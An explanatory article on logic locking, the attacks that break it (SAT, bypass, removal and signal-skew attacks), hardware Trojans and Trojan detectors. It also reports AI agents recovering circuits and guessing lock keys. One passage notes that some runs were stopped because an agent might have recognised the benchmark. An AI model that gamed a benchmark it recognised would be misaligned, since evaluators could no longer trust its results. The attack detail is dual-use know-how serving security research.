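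Recovery can fail even on small designs. Haiku failed in all ten of its LOCA runs on a controller with just 111 gates, while GPT-6.1-sol recovered the same controller every time. A larger chip doesn't necessarily have larger cones, so the rewriting step might also work on larger designs. The whole-design proof is harder to extend. It took at most 251 seconds on the circuits Efe and colleagues tested, but they say sequential proofs limit the size of design LOCA can handle.

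LOCA also requires a single clock, known reset values and gates whose functions are known. Many commercial chips use several clocks, and some designers deliberately hide what their gates do.

LOCA and RTLREX both date from November 2026, and neither team tested the other's method. RTLREX's software is public. Efe and colleagues plan to release their altered and unpublished circuits once a journal or conference accepts their paper. Until then, other researchers can't repeat some of the most informative tests.

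All these tests used error-free netlists. If an analyst rebuilt a netlist from photographs of a chip and misread one wire, LOCA's checker would not detect the error, because it compares the recovered code only with the netlist it was given. It could prove that the code matches the netlist even though both differ from the actual chip.

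## Can a circuit be built so that its function stays hidden?

LOCA's agents had a complete list of gates, which was enough to determine what the circuit did. A chip's owner can try to withhold some of the information needed to do this by using *logic locking*, which adds key inputs to a circuit so that it works correctly only when they carry a secret key. The owner loads the key into the chip's memory after manufacture, so the factory builds the circuit without knowing exactly what it does.

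Roy, Koushanfar and Markov introduced the idea in *EPIC* (2008) to stop factories from making extra chips and selling them. EPIC inserts XOR and XNOR gates at random places in the netlist and connects each one to a bit of the key. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. Suppose the circuit is `y = (a AND b) OR c` and the owner inserts two XOR gates:

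```
y = (((a AND b) XOR k1) OR c) XOR k2
```

The key 00 restores the original function, and each of the other three keys produces a different one. With 01, for example, every output is wrong.

Two plain XOR gates would make a poor lock, because anyone who knew the method would guess that the key is 00. An XNOR gate needs a key bit of 1 instead. According to Xie and Srivastava's *Anti-SAT*, designers can also add inverters, which synthesis then merges into nearby gates, so the type of gate no longer reveals the key bit. Guin and Subramanyan's tutorial *Logic Locking* (2019) describes a lock without such precautions, in which the owner inserts AND gates. Each one passes its other input through only when its key bit is 1, so an attacker can read the key from the netlist.

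The argument that EPIC was secure relied on the number of possible keys. *Threats on Logic Locking* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a small circuit with 20 inputs and 80 key bits has 2^100 combinations of input and key, far too many to try. But an attacker with a working chip can often find the key bits one at a time. In the example, setting `c` to 1 makes the OR gate output 1 whatever `k1` is, so `y` depends only on `k2`. A working chip outputs 1 for this input, so `k2` must be 0. In 2012, Rajendran and colleagues published an attack based on this idea. They also showed how to place key gates that interfere with one another, so that no input isolates a single key bit.

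### Ruling out many keys at once

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, introduced an attack that doesn't need to isolate any bit. The attacker has the locked netlist and an *oracle*, a working, unlocked chip bought on the open market. The *SAT attack* repeats these steps:

1. A SAT solver looks for an input on which two keys produce different outputs. Both keys must fit everything the attacker has observed so far.
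2. The attacker applies this input to the oracle and records the output.
3. The attacker adds the result to the formula as a condition, which rules out every key that would have given a different output.
4. The solver searches again. The attack ends when it proves that no such input remains.

To find the input, the solver uses a miter made of two copies of the locked circuit, with shared ordinary inputs but separate keys. In the example, it might first choose `a` = 0, `b` = 0, `c` = 1, and then set all three to 0:

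| Key (`k1`, `k2`) | Output for (0,0,1) | Output for (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

The oracle outputs 1 for (0,0,1), which rules out 01 and 11, so `k2` must be 0. It outputs 0 for (0,0,0), which rules out 10 and leaves 00 as the only possible key. If each query rules out half the remaining keys, finding an 80-bit key takes only about 80 queries.

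The attacker also knows to stop when no input makes the remaining keys produce different outputs, because those keys then all make the circuit compute the same function. The correct key is always among them, since it matches the oracle on every input, so any remaining key will unlock the chip. Random inputs would not give this guarantee, because two keys could agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next.

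Subramanyan and colleagues tested six published locking schemes and found all of them vulnerable. Their attack unlocked 418 of 441 circuits (95%). According to Xie and Srivastava, it breaks most of these schemes within a few hours. Even when the locks made the circuits 50% larger, it unlocked 86% of them on average within ten hours. Designers had invented simple locks because a proper cipher such as AES would take up too much of the chip and slow it down, according to Subramanyan's blog post *HOST 2015 paper and code online*.

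The attack works only if the attacker can set a circuit's inputs and read its outputs. Manufacturers add wiring for loading and reading flip-flops during tests, and an attacker who can use it can treat each logic cone as a small separate circuit. Guin and Subramanyan describe a chip that blocks reading through this wiring once its key is loaded. This makes the chip harder to query, but an attacker who got past the block could run the same attack.

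### Making each query less useful

The circuit c2670, one of the small ISCAS-85 circuits, resisted the attack best, even though the test set also included multipliers and a DES cipher. Guin and Subramanyan explain that the locked version contained an AND of many inputs, with a key bit XORed into each. The AND outputs 1 for only one combination of inputs, which the key determines. Querying one combination therefore gives the attacker very little information about most keys.

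Researchers then built this property into locks on purpose. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *SARLock*, proposed a circuit that compares the ordinary inputs with the key and flips an output if they match. An extra piece of logic prevents the flip when the key is correct. If *X* is the input, *K* the key and *f* the original function, the circuit computes

```
flip = (X = K) AND (K is not the correct key)
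y    = f(X) XOR flip
```

A wrong key now causes an error on just one input, so each query rules out at most one key. A 20-bit key has 1,048,575 wrong values, and the attacker may need a query for each of them.

Anti-SAT, by Xie and Srivastava, splits the key into two halves, *KA* and *KB*, and uses a function *g* and its opposite:

```
flip = g(X XOR KA) AND NOT g(X XOR KB)
```

If the two halves of the key are equal, the two inputs to the AND are always opposite, so the flip never happens. Suppose *g* is a large AND, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. A query *X* then rules out only wrong keys whose first half is *X* with every bit inverted. If each half has *n* bits, the attack needs 2^*n* queries. A 20-bit Anti-SAT key therefore forces only 1,024 queries, and the owner needs a 40-bit key to force about a million.

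Both schemes have the same weakness: the more queries they force an attack to make, the fewer inputs the average wrong key can fail on. Suppose there are *W* wrong keys and each query can rule out at most *r* of them, so the attack needs at least *W*/*r* queries. Consider a table with a row for every wrong key and a column for every input, where a cell is marked if the key gives a wrong output. No column has more than *r* marks, so at most a fraction *r*/*W* of the cells are marked. The average wrong key therefore fails on at most that fraction of inputs. If the limit on *r* guarantees a million queries, the average wrong key fails on at most one input in a million.

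*Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) claims to prove that the trade-off holds for all logic locking. The trade-off conflicts with what a lock is supposed to do. In the 2026 lecture *Reverse Engineering, Overbuilding, and Logic Locking*, Pearce says that a wrong key should ideally change half the output bits. With a wrong 64-bit SARLock key, a circuit that received a billion random inputs a second would give a wrong output about once every 585 years, which might be too rare to matter to someone selling pirated chips.

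Attackers soon exploited this. AppSAT runs the SAT attack for a while, then tests one of the remaining keys on random inputs and stops if the error rate is low enough. A *bypass attack* loads any wrong key, uses a solver to find the few inputs on which the circuit fails, and adds a small circuit that corrects the outputs for those inputs.

Owners can combine SARLock with an older lock so that a wrong key causes many errors. But the *Double-DIP* attack uses only inputs that rule out at least two wrong keys at once. With SARLock alone, an input rules out at most one wrong key, so the attack finds only the older lock's key. The attacker can then bypass SARLock as before.

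Another possible defence, used by Full-Lock, is to make each query take the solver longer instead of forcing more queries. Heule and Pileggi (2020) changed how they wrote Full-Lock's circuits as formulas and removed equivalent cases that the solver would otherwise search separately. They could then solve circuits in seconds that had previously gone unsolved for 15 days. A lock that relies on slow solving may therefore fail if somebody finds a better way to state the problem.

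### The lock leaves traces

A circuit that almost never changes an output is unusual, and an attacker can look for it. In the plain form of SARLock, the comparator is separate from the original circuit, so an attacker can use a *removal attack* to find it and cut it out without the key.

Anti-SAT is harder to spot by its wiring, but one of its gates combines a signal that is almost always 0 with another that is almost always 1. ANDing many inputs produces this kind of skew. If every input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the AND of two inputs is 1 a quarter of the time, and the AND of 20 is 1 about once in a million. The *signal probability skew attack* estimates how often each wire is 1 and looks for a gate that receives such a pair of signals. The attacker then fixes the gate's output at 0, as the correct key would. Disguising the block makes this attack harder, but another attack finds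 the gate where all the Anti-SAT key bits come together, with about half arriving through each input.

*Stripped-functionality logic locking* (SFLL) tries to make removal useless by putting an error in the original circuit. In the simplest version, the owner picks a secret input *P* and changes the circuit so that it gives the wrong output for *P*. A separate restore unit flips the output whenever the input equals the key:

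```
y = f(X) XOR (X = P) XOR (X = K)
```

When *K* equals *P*, the two flips cancel. Removing the restore unit leaves the error at *P*. A more general version flips the output for every input that differs from *P* in exactly *h* bits. With a 20-bit key and *h* = 2, there are 190 such inputs. The owner can increase *h* to cause more errors, but the counting argument still applies, so more errors reduce the number of queries an attacker is guaranteed to need.

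But the altered circuit has to recognise *P*, so *P* is present in the netlist in some form. In the simplest version, the logic that recognises it outputs 1 for exactly one input. An attacker who isolates this logic can use a SAT solver to find that input, which is the key. For other values of *h*, the logic that measures the distance from *P* also has distinctive mathematical properties. Sirone and Subramanyan's 2019 *FALL* attack uses these properties to find the logic and recover *P* without an oracle. Guin and Subramanyan concluded that no published locking scheme was known to be secure.

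Other attacks use machine learning to infer keys from a circuit's structure. Efe and colleagues cite SAIL, GNNUnlock and OMLA. An attacker can make training examples by locking other circuits with known keys and running them through synthesis. The model may then learn differences between key bits of 0 and 1 that no person has noticed.

Researchers are still proposing new locks. *Late Breaking Results* (2024) describes the SAT attack as a standard way to evaluate them. In November 2025, Karn, Mankali and colleagues published *Logic Encryption: This Time for Real*. The group includes Sinanoglu, one of SARLock's inventors, and Alrahis, who led the work on GNNUnlock and OMLA. A new scheme may resist every known attack, but several earlier ones also did when they first appeared.

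### Hiding the structure, the key or the gates

An owner can scramble a circuit's structure, withhold a key, or hide what individual gates compute. Efe and colleagues tested LOCA against all three. An interpretability researcher who has a network's weights faces only the problem of structure, because no key or gate function is hidden.

Efe and colleagues tried to hide the structure of three circuits by changing them in ways that preserved their function. They gave signals misleading names, ran synthesis again with different settings, moved flip-flops to different points in the logic, duplicated flip-flops, and changed how state machines encoded their states. LOCA with Haiku still recovered the design in 35 of 39 runs. In three of the four failures, a safeguard had stopped the run because a name suggested that an agent might have recognised the benchmark. LOCA also sometimes fails on the unprotected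 circuits, so these tests show no clear benefit from the changes.

The defender did better in a different test. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Component Recovery in Protected Netlist Circuit Designs*, Mcdonald, Parnell and colleagues (2022) tested four methods of hiding a circuit's components against seven versions of a program that matches pieces of a netlist with a library. Two of the methods hid 95% of the original components.

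*Boundary blurring*, one method in the study, changes a gate at the edge of a component, for instance from NAND to NOR, and adds logic further along to correct the signal. An adder changed this way no longer computes a sum at its own outputs, so library matching fails. LOCA can succeed without finding the original components, because it only has to write shorter code that behaves the same. Efe and colleagues did not test LOCA against boundary blurring, so these results don't show how it would perform.

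Withholding a key had a clearer effect. Efe and colleagues applied six XOR/XNOR locks, with 8- or 16-bit keys, to three circuits. In all eight runs, LOCA produced code that was equivalent to the locked circuit and still had the key inputs. No run recovered the original design, because the netlist is consistent with any key.

Yet GPT-6.1-sol could often guess the key from the netlist or from LOCA's code. It guessed all six keys at least once and was right in 69 of 120 replies, while the Claude models were right in 6 of 150. For one 16-bit lock, it was right in 9 of 10 replies using only the netlist, while a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance. It was also right in 27 of 80 replies for the unpublished circuits, so it can't have relied entirely on memorized public designs. The tests don't show which clues it used. A wrong key may turn a sensible counter into something no engineer would write,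 and synthesis may leave traces of the right key.

An attacker without a working chip cannot confirm a guess. Agreement between guesses doesn't help much, since Haiku gave the same wrong key for one circuit in all ten replies when it worked from the recovered code. The lock prevented confirmed recovery in these tests, but it would not protect a chip that attackers can buy, because they could check each guess against it or run the SAT attack.

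Some locks use a sequence of inputs instead of a fixed key. An added state machine holds the circuit in reset until someone enters the right sequence. Haiku identified a working sequence in 52 of 60 replies. A random sequence would have worked at most once in 14 tries on one circuit and once in 254 on the others. Unlike the key to an XOR lock, the sequence has to be in the netlist, because the state machine must recognise it. The same is true of SFLL's protected input.

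A manufacturer can hide what the gates compute by *camouflaging* them, making different gates look alike so that an analyst with photographs of the chip can't tell, for example, an AND from an OR. An attacker with a working chip can treat each uncertain gate as if an unknown key selected its function. *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015) reports an attack that takes minutes, although earlier work had appeared to show that the time needed to identify the gates would grow exponentially with the number camouflaged.

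Efe and colleagues tested camouflaging without a working chip. In a circuit of only 43 gates, they gave each type of gate a false label and used it consistently, so that every gate labelled OR might really be an AND. They assumed that the attacker knew how the defender had synthesised the circuit, and they used simulation to rule out impossible assignments of functions to labels, but 379 possible assignments remained.

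They ran LOCA on the true assignment and eight of the others. The true one gave the shortest code, but the margin was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Sonnet also wrote compact code for false assignments. An equivalence proof can't show which assignment is true, because it assumes the attacker's assignment is correct, just as it would assume a misread wire was correct.

### What cryptography can promise

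Cryptographers usually define what an attacker must be unable to do, then try to prove that a scheme meets the definition. Guin and Subramanyan proposed such a definition for locking. The attacker chooses two circuits, the owner locks one of them with a secret key, and the attacker examines the result and guesses which one was locked. The attacker can repeat this with other pairs. A lock is secure if no practical attacker can guess much better than chance.

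This definition covers attacks on a circuit's structure as well as attacks with an oracle, since an attacker who chose both circuits already knows their correct outputs. Guin and Subramanyan knew of no lock that met the definition and offered it as a challenge to other researchers. They acknowledged that it may be stricter than necessary against an attacker who has no working chip.

Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can rewrite every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what people could learn by running it. They did this by constructing programs that give away a secret to anyone who has a working version of the code, however scrambled. Guin and Subramanyan argue that this theorem doesn't apply to locking, because Barak's rewritten programs work without a key. They add that nobody has proved secure locking impossible, though someone still might.

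*Indistinguishability obfuscation* is a weaker goal that the theorem does not rule out. It requires that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. This would hide which circuit the designer started from, including any words and modules that the function doesn't reveal. The patent filing *Logic Encryption For Integrated Circuit Protection* proposes using it in chips, and cryptographers have used related ideas to study hidden backdoors in neural networks.

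But indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't hide the function from someone who has the circuit, because they can run it on any input. It doesn't prevent copying either, since the obfuscated circuit works without a key. Known general constructions are also far too large for ordinary chips, where even AES needs too much hardware to be used as a lock.

For an owner who only wants to keep a function secret from the factory, an FPGA is a practical alternative because the factory never sees the circuit. The owner then has to protect the configuration file as carefully as a cryptographic key, which Apple did not do for the iPhone chip.

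## What is a hardware Trojan, and why do tests miss it?

Logic locking protects a chip's owner from a factory that might copy the design. The factory could also insert a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to the design. So could anyone else who handles the design before the chip reaches a customer.

Most Trojans have two parts. The *trigger* detects a rare condition, and the *payload* does the harm when that condition occurs. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, give an example from a circuit that receives data. Its trigger detects bytes that read the same backwards, and its payload stops a counter from resetting. In simplified form:

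```
trigger = (d7 = d0) AND (d6 = d1) AND (d5 = d2) AND (d4 = d3)
reset   = reset_request AND NOT trigger
```

One byte in 16 has this pattern, so random data would soon trigger the Trojan, although Popryho and colleagues call the pattern rare. A tester would still have to notice that the counter had failed to reset. Other payloads on the paper's list add one to a result, trap a state machine in one state, or leak data by delaying an output.

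*A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a much rarer trigger that a University of Florida team made and hid in an S-box, the part of an AES cipher that replaces each byte with another. After three particular bytes arrive in a row, the payload leaks the secret key through a status light, one bit at a time. The chance of this sequence occurring at random is 1 in 2^24, or about 1 in 17 million, per clock cycle.

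### Where a Trojan can enter

Chip designers buy many of their circuit blocks from other companies, use software from others to turn the design into gates, and send the finished layout to a foundry. According to *DELTA* (2022), attackers can insert digital Trojans at almost every stage. The stage determines who still has a clean version:

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Remaining clean version |
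|---|---|---|
| Purchased block | The block's RTL or netlist | Possibly none outside the supplier |
| Design tool | The netlist or layout | The design team's RTL |
| Foundry | The layout or the manufacturing steps | The design team's RTL, netlist and layout |

If a synthesis program adds a Trojan, an equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist can expose it, provided the checking program has not been compromised too. The same check would miss a Trojan in a purchased block, because the RTL already contains it. A Trojan added at the foundry is in neither the RTL nor the netlist, so finding it requires examining the chip itself.

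A foundry attacker has less freedom. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, assume an attacker who receives only the shapes of the layout and can't enlarge the chip or move its components. This attacker must first do some reverse engineering to find which wires and flip-flops are worth attacking. The work may not take long. Eurasia Review's *Threat Of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than Thought* describes an experiment at Tallinn University of Technology in which researchers played a single rogue engineer at a foundry, using ordinary design software, including a feature meant for small last-minute corrections. Once they had worked out their method, they inserted four Trojans into a finished layout in just over an hour.

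### A thousand gates in a processor

Software depends on the processor to carry out its instructions correctly, and usually can't check that it does. In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues showed in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* how little an attacker would have to add to a processor to exploit this. They modified the Leon3, an open-source processor with 1,787,958 gates, in two ways.

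One modification used 959 gates. When a chosen sequence of bytes passes through the processor, the circuit that protects memory stops checking whether a program is allowed to read or change it. An ordinary program can then alter the operating system's data, and King and colleagues wrote one that did this to take full control of the machine.

The other used 1,341 gates and added a hidden mode, in which the processor runs the attacker's instructions from a reserved part of its internal memory. The attack starts when the attacker sends the computer an unrequested network packet. The operating system reads the packet to check it for errors, which sets off the trigger, and then discards it. The processor loads the packet's contents as a hidden program, which makes the login check accept the password "letmein" for any account. After the attacker logs in, the program removes itself.

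King and colleagues tested this attack on an FPGA running Linux. Their benchmark programs ran about 0.02% slower than when an attacker already knew the real password. If they left the hidden program running, the slowdown was 13%, which an owner might notice.

Most of the payload is software, so the attacker can replace it after the chip is in use. An analyst who understood every gate of this processor would find a detector for a byte sequence and a way to run hidden code, but nothing in the netlist about passwords.

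### How long would random testing take?

Suppose a trigger responds to one particular 32-bit value. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so a tester who tries a billion random ones a second will hit it after about four seconds on average. For a 64-bit value, the average is about 585 years, the same as the wait for a wrong 64-bit SARLock key to cause an error.

The attacker needs very few gates to do this. Comparing 64 bits with a fixed value takes 63 two-input AND gates, plus an inverter for each 0 in the value. Each further bit adds one or two gates and doubles the expected time before random tests set off the trigger. At a billion random tests a second, the Florida team's three-byte trigger would go off after only about 17 milliseconds on average. Tests could still miss it if they ran in a simulator, which is far slower than a chip, or didn't use random data.

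A trigger can also depend on a sequence of inputs. Eight particular bytes in a row are as unlikely as one particular 64-bit value, and the trigger only has to examine eight data wires at a time. Other triggers depend on the circuit's internal state. If a trigger counts clock ticks, no choice of inputs will set it off early. At a billion ticks a second, a 56-bit counter takes more than two years of continuous operation to overflow.

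Testers can't solve this problem by trying every state. King and colleagues calculate that a processor with 16 registers and two modest caches has at least 2^655,872 states, a number with about 197,000 digits. They think testing could well miss a malicious circuit even if the attacker took no precautions.

### What the specification leaves out

A functional test applies inputs and compares the outputs with the specification. For an S-box, a tester can try all 256 input bytes and check that each output is correct. The Florida team's Trojan could pass every such test, because leaking a key through a status light doesn't require changing any of the S-box's outputs.

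A formal proof that the S-box always gives the right byte could succeed too, because it doesn't cover the light. Somebody has to think to require that the key never affects the light. In the Florida demonstration, a formal check proved that the design could leak data it should keep private. But the team had designed and planted the Trojan themselves, and their simulation used the exact trigger.

A complete specification would state what every output must be in every clock cycle, after every possible sequence of inputs. Any Trojan that changed an output would violate it, and a completed equivalence check would find the violation, however rare the trigger. Popryho and colleagues agree that formal methods give strong guarantees when the specification is precise and complete. They add that writing such a specification takes a lot of work, that proofs require a lot of computation when circuits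 have many stored states, and that a failed check may not show which gates are responsible.

A complete specification of a multiplier takes one line, but one for a processor would be almost a second design, and the owner would have to trust whoever wrote it. Even that specification would cover only digital outputs, so a chip with a Trojan that leaked a key through its power consumption could still meet it.

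LOCA's equivalence proofs can't replace a specification, because if the netlist contains a Trojan, any code equivalent to it must contain the Trojan too. The shorter code might make the Trojan easier for a person to notice.

### Ranking the wires that are hardest to exercise

Attackers want triggers that are hard to set off, and defenders want to know where attackers could put them. Both can use SCOAP, the Sandia Controllability/Observability Analysis Program, which gives every wire three scores. CC0 and CC1 estimate how hard it is to set the wire to 0 or to 1 (its *controllability*). CO estimates how hard it is to make the wire's value visible at an output (its *observability*).

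The chip's inputs have CC0 = CC1 = 1, and its outputs have CO = 0. For an AND gate with inputs `x1` and `x2` and output `y`, the rules are:

```
CC1(y)  = CC1(x1) + CC1(x2) + 1
CC0(y)  = min(CC0(x1), CC0(x2)) + 1
CO(x1)  = CO(y) + CC1(x2) + 1
```

Setting an AND gate's output to 1 requires both inputs to be 1, so the efforts of setting each input are added. A single 0 input makes the output 0, so only the effort of setting the easier input counts. Observing `x1` through the gate requires `x2` to be 1, since otherwise the output is 0 whatever `x1` is. OR gates follow the same rules with 0 and 1 swapped.

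Suppose a trigger detects four 1s using three two-input AND gates. Two of the gates each combine a pair of inputs and have a CC1 of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The last gate combines their outputs and has a CC1 of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and a CC0 of 3. The CC1 is 63 for a trigger that detects 32 ones and 127 for one that detects 64. The score only doubles, though the 64-bit trigger is about four billion times rarer, because SCOAP adds the scores of a gate's inputs, while their probabilities would multiply. The scores can therefore be used to rank wires, but not to predict how often a wire will change.

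Popryho and colleagues combine the three scores into one measure of rarity:

```
R = max(CC0, CC1) + α × CO,   with α between 0.5 and 1
```

The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the netlist. Scoring one with 2.24 million connections took them about 16 minutes.

Some detectors flag high-scoring wires as suspicious, but wires that aren't part of a Trojan can also score highly. Popryho and colleagues found that wires deeper in the ibex processor's logic tended to have higher scores, because the effort of observing them adds up from gate to gate.

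Their version of SCOAP also treats every flip-flop's output as a chip input, which hides how hard it is to reach a particular state. In the trigger that needs eight particular bytes in a row, for example, each step can combine eight data bits with one flip-flop that records whether the previous step succeeded. If all the required bits are 1s, each step has a CC1 of only 17, although random testing would take centuries to produce the whole sequence.

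### Changes that a netlist doesn't show

Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) proposed that an attacker could make a Trojan by changing the dopants in existing transistors. Yang and colleagues explain that this effectively fixes a transistor's input at 0 or 1. The attacker adds no gates or wires, and the circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers", according to Becker's team (quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*).

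The netlist would show an ordinary gate, but the gate on the chip behaves differently. A netlist rebuilt from photographs of the wiring would contain the same mistake.

The Trojan has to use circuits already on the chip, so the attacker can't easily give it a complicated trigger. According to Yang and colleagues, this makes functional tests more likely to expose it. Becker and colleagues used the design of Intel's random number generator as one of their test cases. It is a sensible target because a tester can't compare a random number with a correct answer.

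Yang and colleagues built a Trojan with a rare trigger that takes up about as much room as a single gate. They replaced the usual digital counter, which needs hundreds of gates, with an analogue circuit containing capacitors, which store electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches on, a small capacitor passes some charge to a larger one and raises its voltage by

```
ΔV = C_small × (V_supply - V) / (C_small + C_large)
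```

where *V* is the larger capacitor's voltage beforehand. If the larger capacitor has nine times the capacity of the small one, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. Ignoring leakage, the voltage passes half the supply after seven steps. When it crosses a threshold, the circuit forces a chosen flip-flop to a new value.

Charge also leaks away all the time, so the voltage stays low unless the wire switches often. The team chose a wire that ordinary programs rarely switch but a specially written program can switch rapidly. The flip-flop they attacked records whether the running program has full control of the processor. They had the chip manufactured, and their program gained this control on it. Their benchmark programs did not set off the trigger.

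The foundry attacker adds this circuit in an empty part of the finished layout, so it isn't in the designer's netlist. A netlist rebuilt from the chip might contain one extra component, but AND, OR and NOT can't describe what that component does. A digital simulator or SAT solver would need a separate model of how the charge builds up.

### Have Trojans turned up outside the laboratory?

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. King and colleagues had cited a 2005 US Defense Department report that warned of an "enormous and increasing" opportunity for attack. They also gave examples of tampering, including iPods sold with a virus and bugged typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow, but noted that none of these attacks used malicious circuits.

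In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012), Skorobogatov and Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA from Actel, which by then belonged to Microsemi. The claim is disputed, and Becker and colleagues evidently did not count it. Skorobogatov and Woods had extracted a secret key that gave access to undocumented functions of the chip's test port. They said an attacker with the key could disable the chip's security and read out a customer's design. No software update could remove these functions because they were in the silicon.

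Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass users' security. The company said customers had to enter a passcode to reach the internal test mode, according to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim*. Robert Graham argued in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012) that the researchers had no evidence of a deliberate backdoor. He also criticised Microsemi for ignoring their main finding, that the researchers could read out designs although the company had said this was impossible. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed the backdoor was the factory's test interface.

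Press reports blamed China. Skorobogatov denied having done so himself, but he had earlier sent government officials a letter that stressed the chip's manufacture in China, compared the backdoor to a weapon and asked for more funding. The finding seems sound, but the evidence points to a test feature that the manufacturer built in, not a change smuggled into the design. Netlist analysis might have found the feature, but it can't establish what a designer intended.

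In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'* reports the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown technology, and Nvidia's denial. Huang's *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don’t Have Back Doors* adds that some US policymakers had recently called for location checks in advanced chips. Neither article includes technical evidence of a backdoor.

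The best-confirmed recent case involved hardware implants rather than a modified chip. In October 2026, Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, confirmed that it had found implants in devices from a reseller in Southeast Asia. According to The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026), the implant captures the owner's recovery phrase during setup and transmits it over the mobile network. Outside researchers estimated the losses at more than $86 million, but Ledger had not verified that figure.

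Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) reports Mark Karpelès's account of opening a device he had bought in Malaysia and finding a small circuit board under the screen. The device had arrived in intact shrink wrap. It passed Ledger's authenticity check because its security chip was genuine, so even a perfect netlist of that chip would not have revealed the added board.

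An attacker who can physically open a device has little reason to corrupt a foundry, which may be why confirmed cases of Trojans inside chips are so hard to find. Another possible reason is that few people look. King and colleagues put the cost of reverse engineering one chip at up to $250,000. We can't tell from the public record how common such Trojans are, and researchers mostly have to test their detectors on Trojans that they or their colleagues built.

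## Can a Trojan be found by analysing the netlist?

An analyst who has a netlist but no clean version to compare it with can still search for logic that looks out of place. A program can do this search only if someone has decided in advance what malicious logic looks like, and the program will miss a Trojan that looks different.

### Logic that the tests never use

A trigger has to stay silent while engineers test the design, so one clue is logic that no test has used. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, introduced a detector based on this clue, called *unused circuit identification* (UCI). It flags circuits that none of the design team's tests activate. The Trojan that stops a counter from resetting is a simple example:

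```
reset = reset_request AND NOT trigger
```

If `trigger` is 0 in every test, `reset` always equals `reset_request`. The AND gate is then suspicious, because a plain wire would have produced the same output.

A legitimate circuit can also go unused in tests, for instance if it handles a rare error. Hicks and colleagues allowed for this in their wider system, BlueChip, which replaces the suspicious circuit with hardware that triggers software whenever a program needs the missing part. The software does the same job more slowly, so a false alarm slows the chip somewhat but doesn't break it.

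Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013), in *VeriTrust*, looked for suspicious inputs instead of suspicious gates. They had observed that Trojans usually have dedicated trigger inputs, which the circuit's normal function doesn't need. VeriTrust therefore checks whether the behaviour seen in tests could be explained without a given input. In the example, the tests cover only two of the four possible cases:

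| `reset_request` | `trigger` | `reset` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Never tested |
| 1 | 1 | Never tested |

The formula `reset = reset_request` fits everything in the table, so `trigger` is unnecessary and VeriTrust flags it. More thorough tests reduce false alarms from both detectors, because a legitimate input stops looking unnecessary once a test has shown what it does.

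### Inputs that almost never matter

FANCI, which Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan published in 2013, doesn't use tests. It looks for nearly unused logic by calculating how often each input can affect an output. The *control value* of an input *x* is

```
settings of the other inputs for which flipping x changes the output
--------------------------------------------------------------------
               all settings of the other inputs
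```

In a two-input AND gate, flipping one input changes the output only if the other input is 1. That is one of two possible settings, so the control value is 0.5. In a 16-input AND gate, flipping one input changes the output only if the other 15 are all 1. That is one of 2^15 possible settings, so the control value is 1/32,768, or about 0.00003.

All three inputs of a slice of the select register have a control value of 0.5. In a trigger that recognises one 64-bit value, each bit has a control value of 1/2^63. The other 63 bits have too many settings to test them all, but an analyst can estimate the control value from a random sample. A sample of a few thousand settings would almost certainly give an estimate of zero, which is enough to mark the input as suspicious.

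A Trojan-free circuit that detects a particular number also has inputs with very low control values. The 22-bit counter that Gascón's team analysed has to detect the value at which it restarts, and comparing 22 bits with one fixed value gives each bit a control value of about one in two million. SARLock's comparator would look suspicious for the same reason.

COTD, which Salmani published in 2017, uses the SCOAP scores described in the previous section. It relies on the assumption that Trojan gates are unusually hard to control or observe, so it searches for gates whose scores stand out from the rest. Gates that aren't part of a Trojan can also have scores that stand out.

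Researchers later built Trojans that evaded the detectors by satisfying their assumptions about ordinary logic. Attackers can read about published detectors, so a clean result from one is weak evidence that a design has no Trojan built to evade it. In *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit*, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) tested FANCI in an exercise with separate attackers and defenders, because tests on known attacks don't always reflect how a live attacker behaves.

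HAWKEYE finds ciphers by looking for a pattern, but Trojans have no comparable pattern. A Trojan has to go unnoticed during tests, and many different structures can do that.

### Learning from labelled gates

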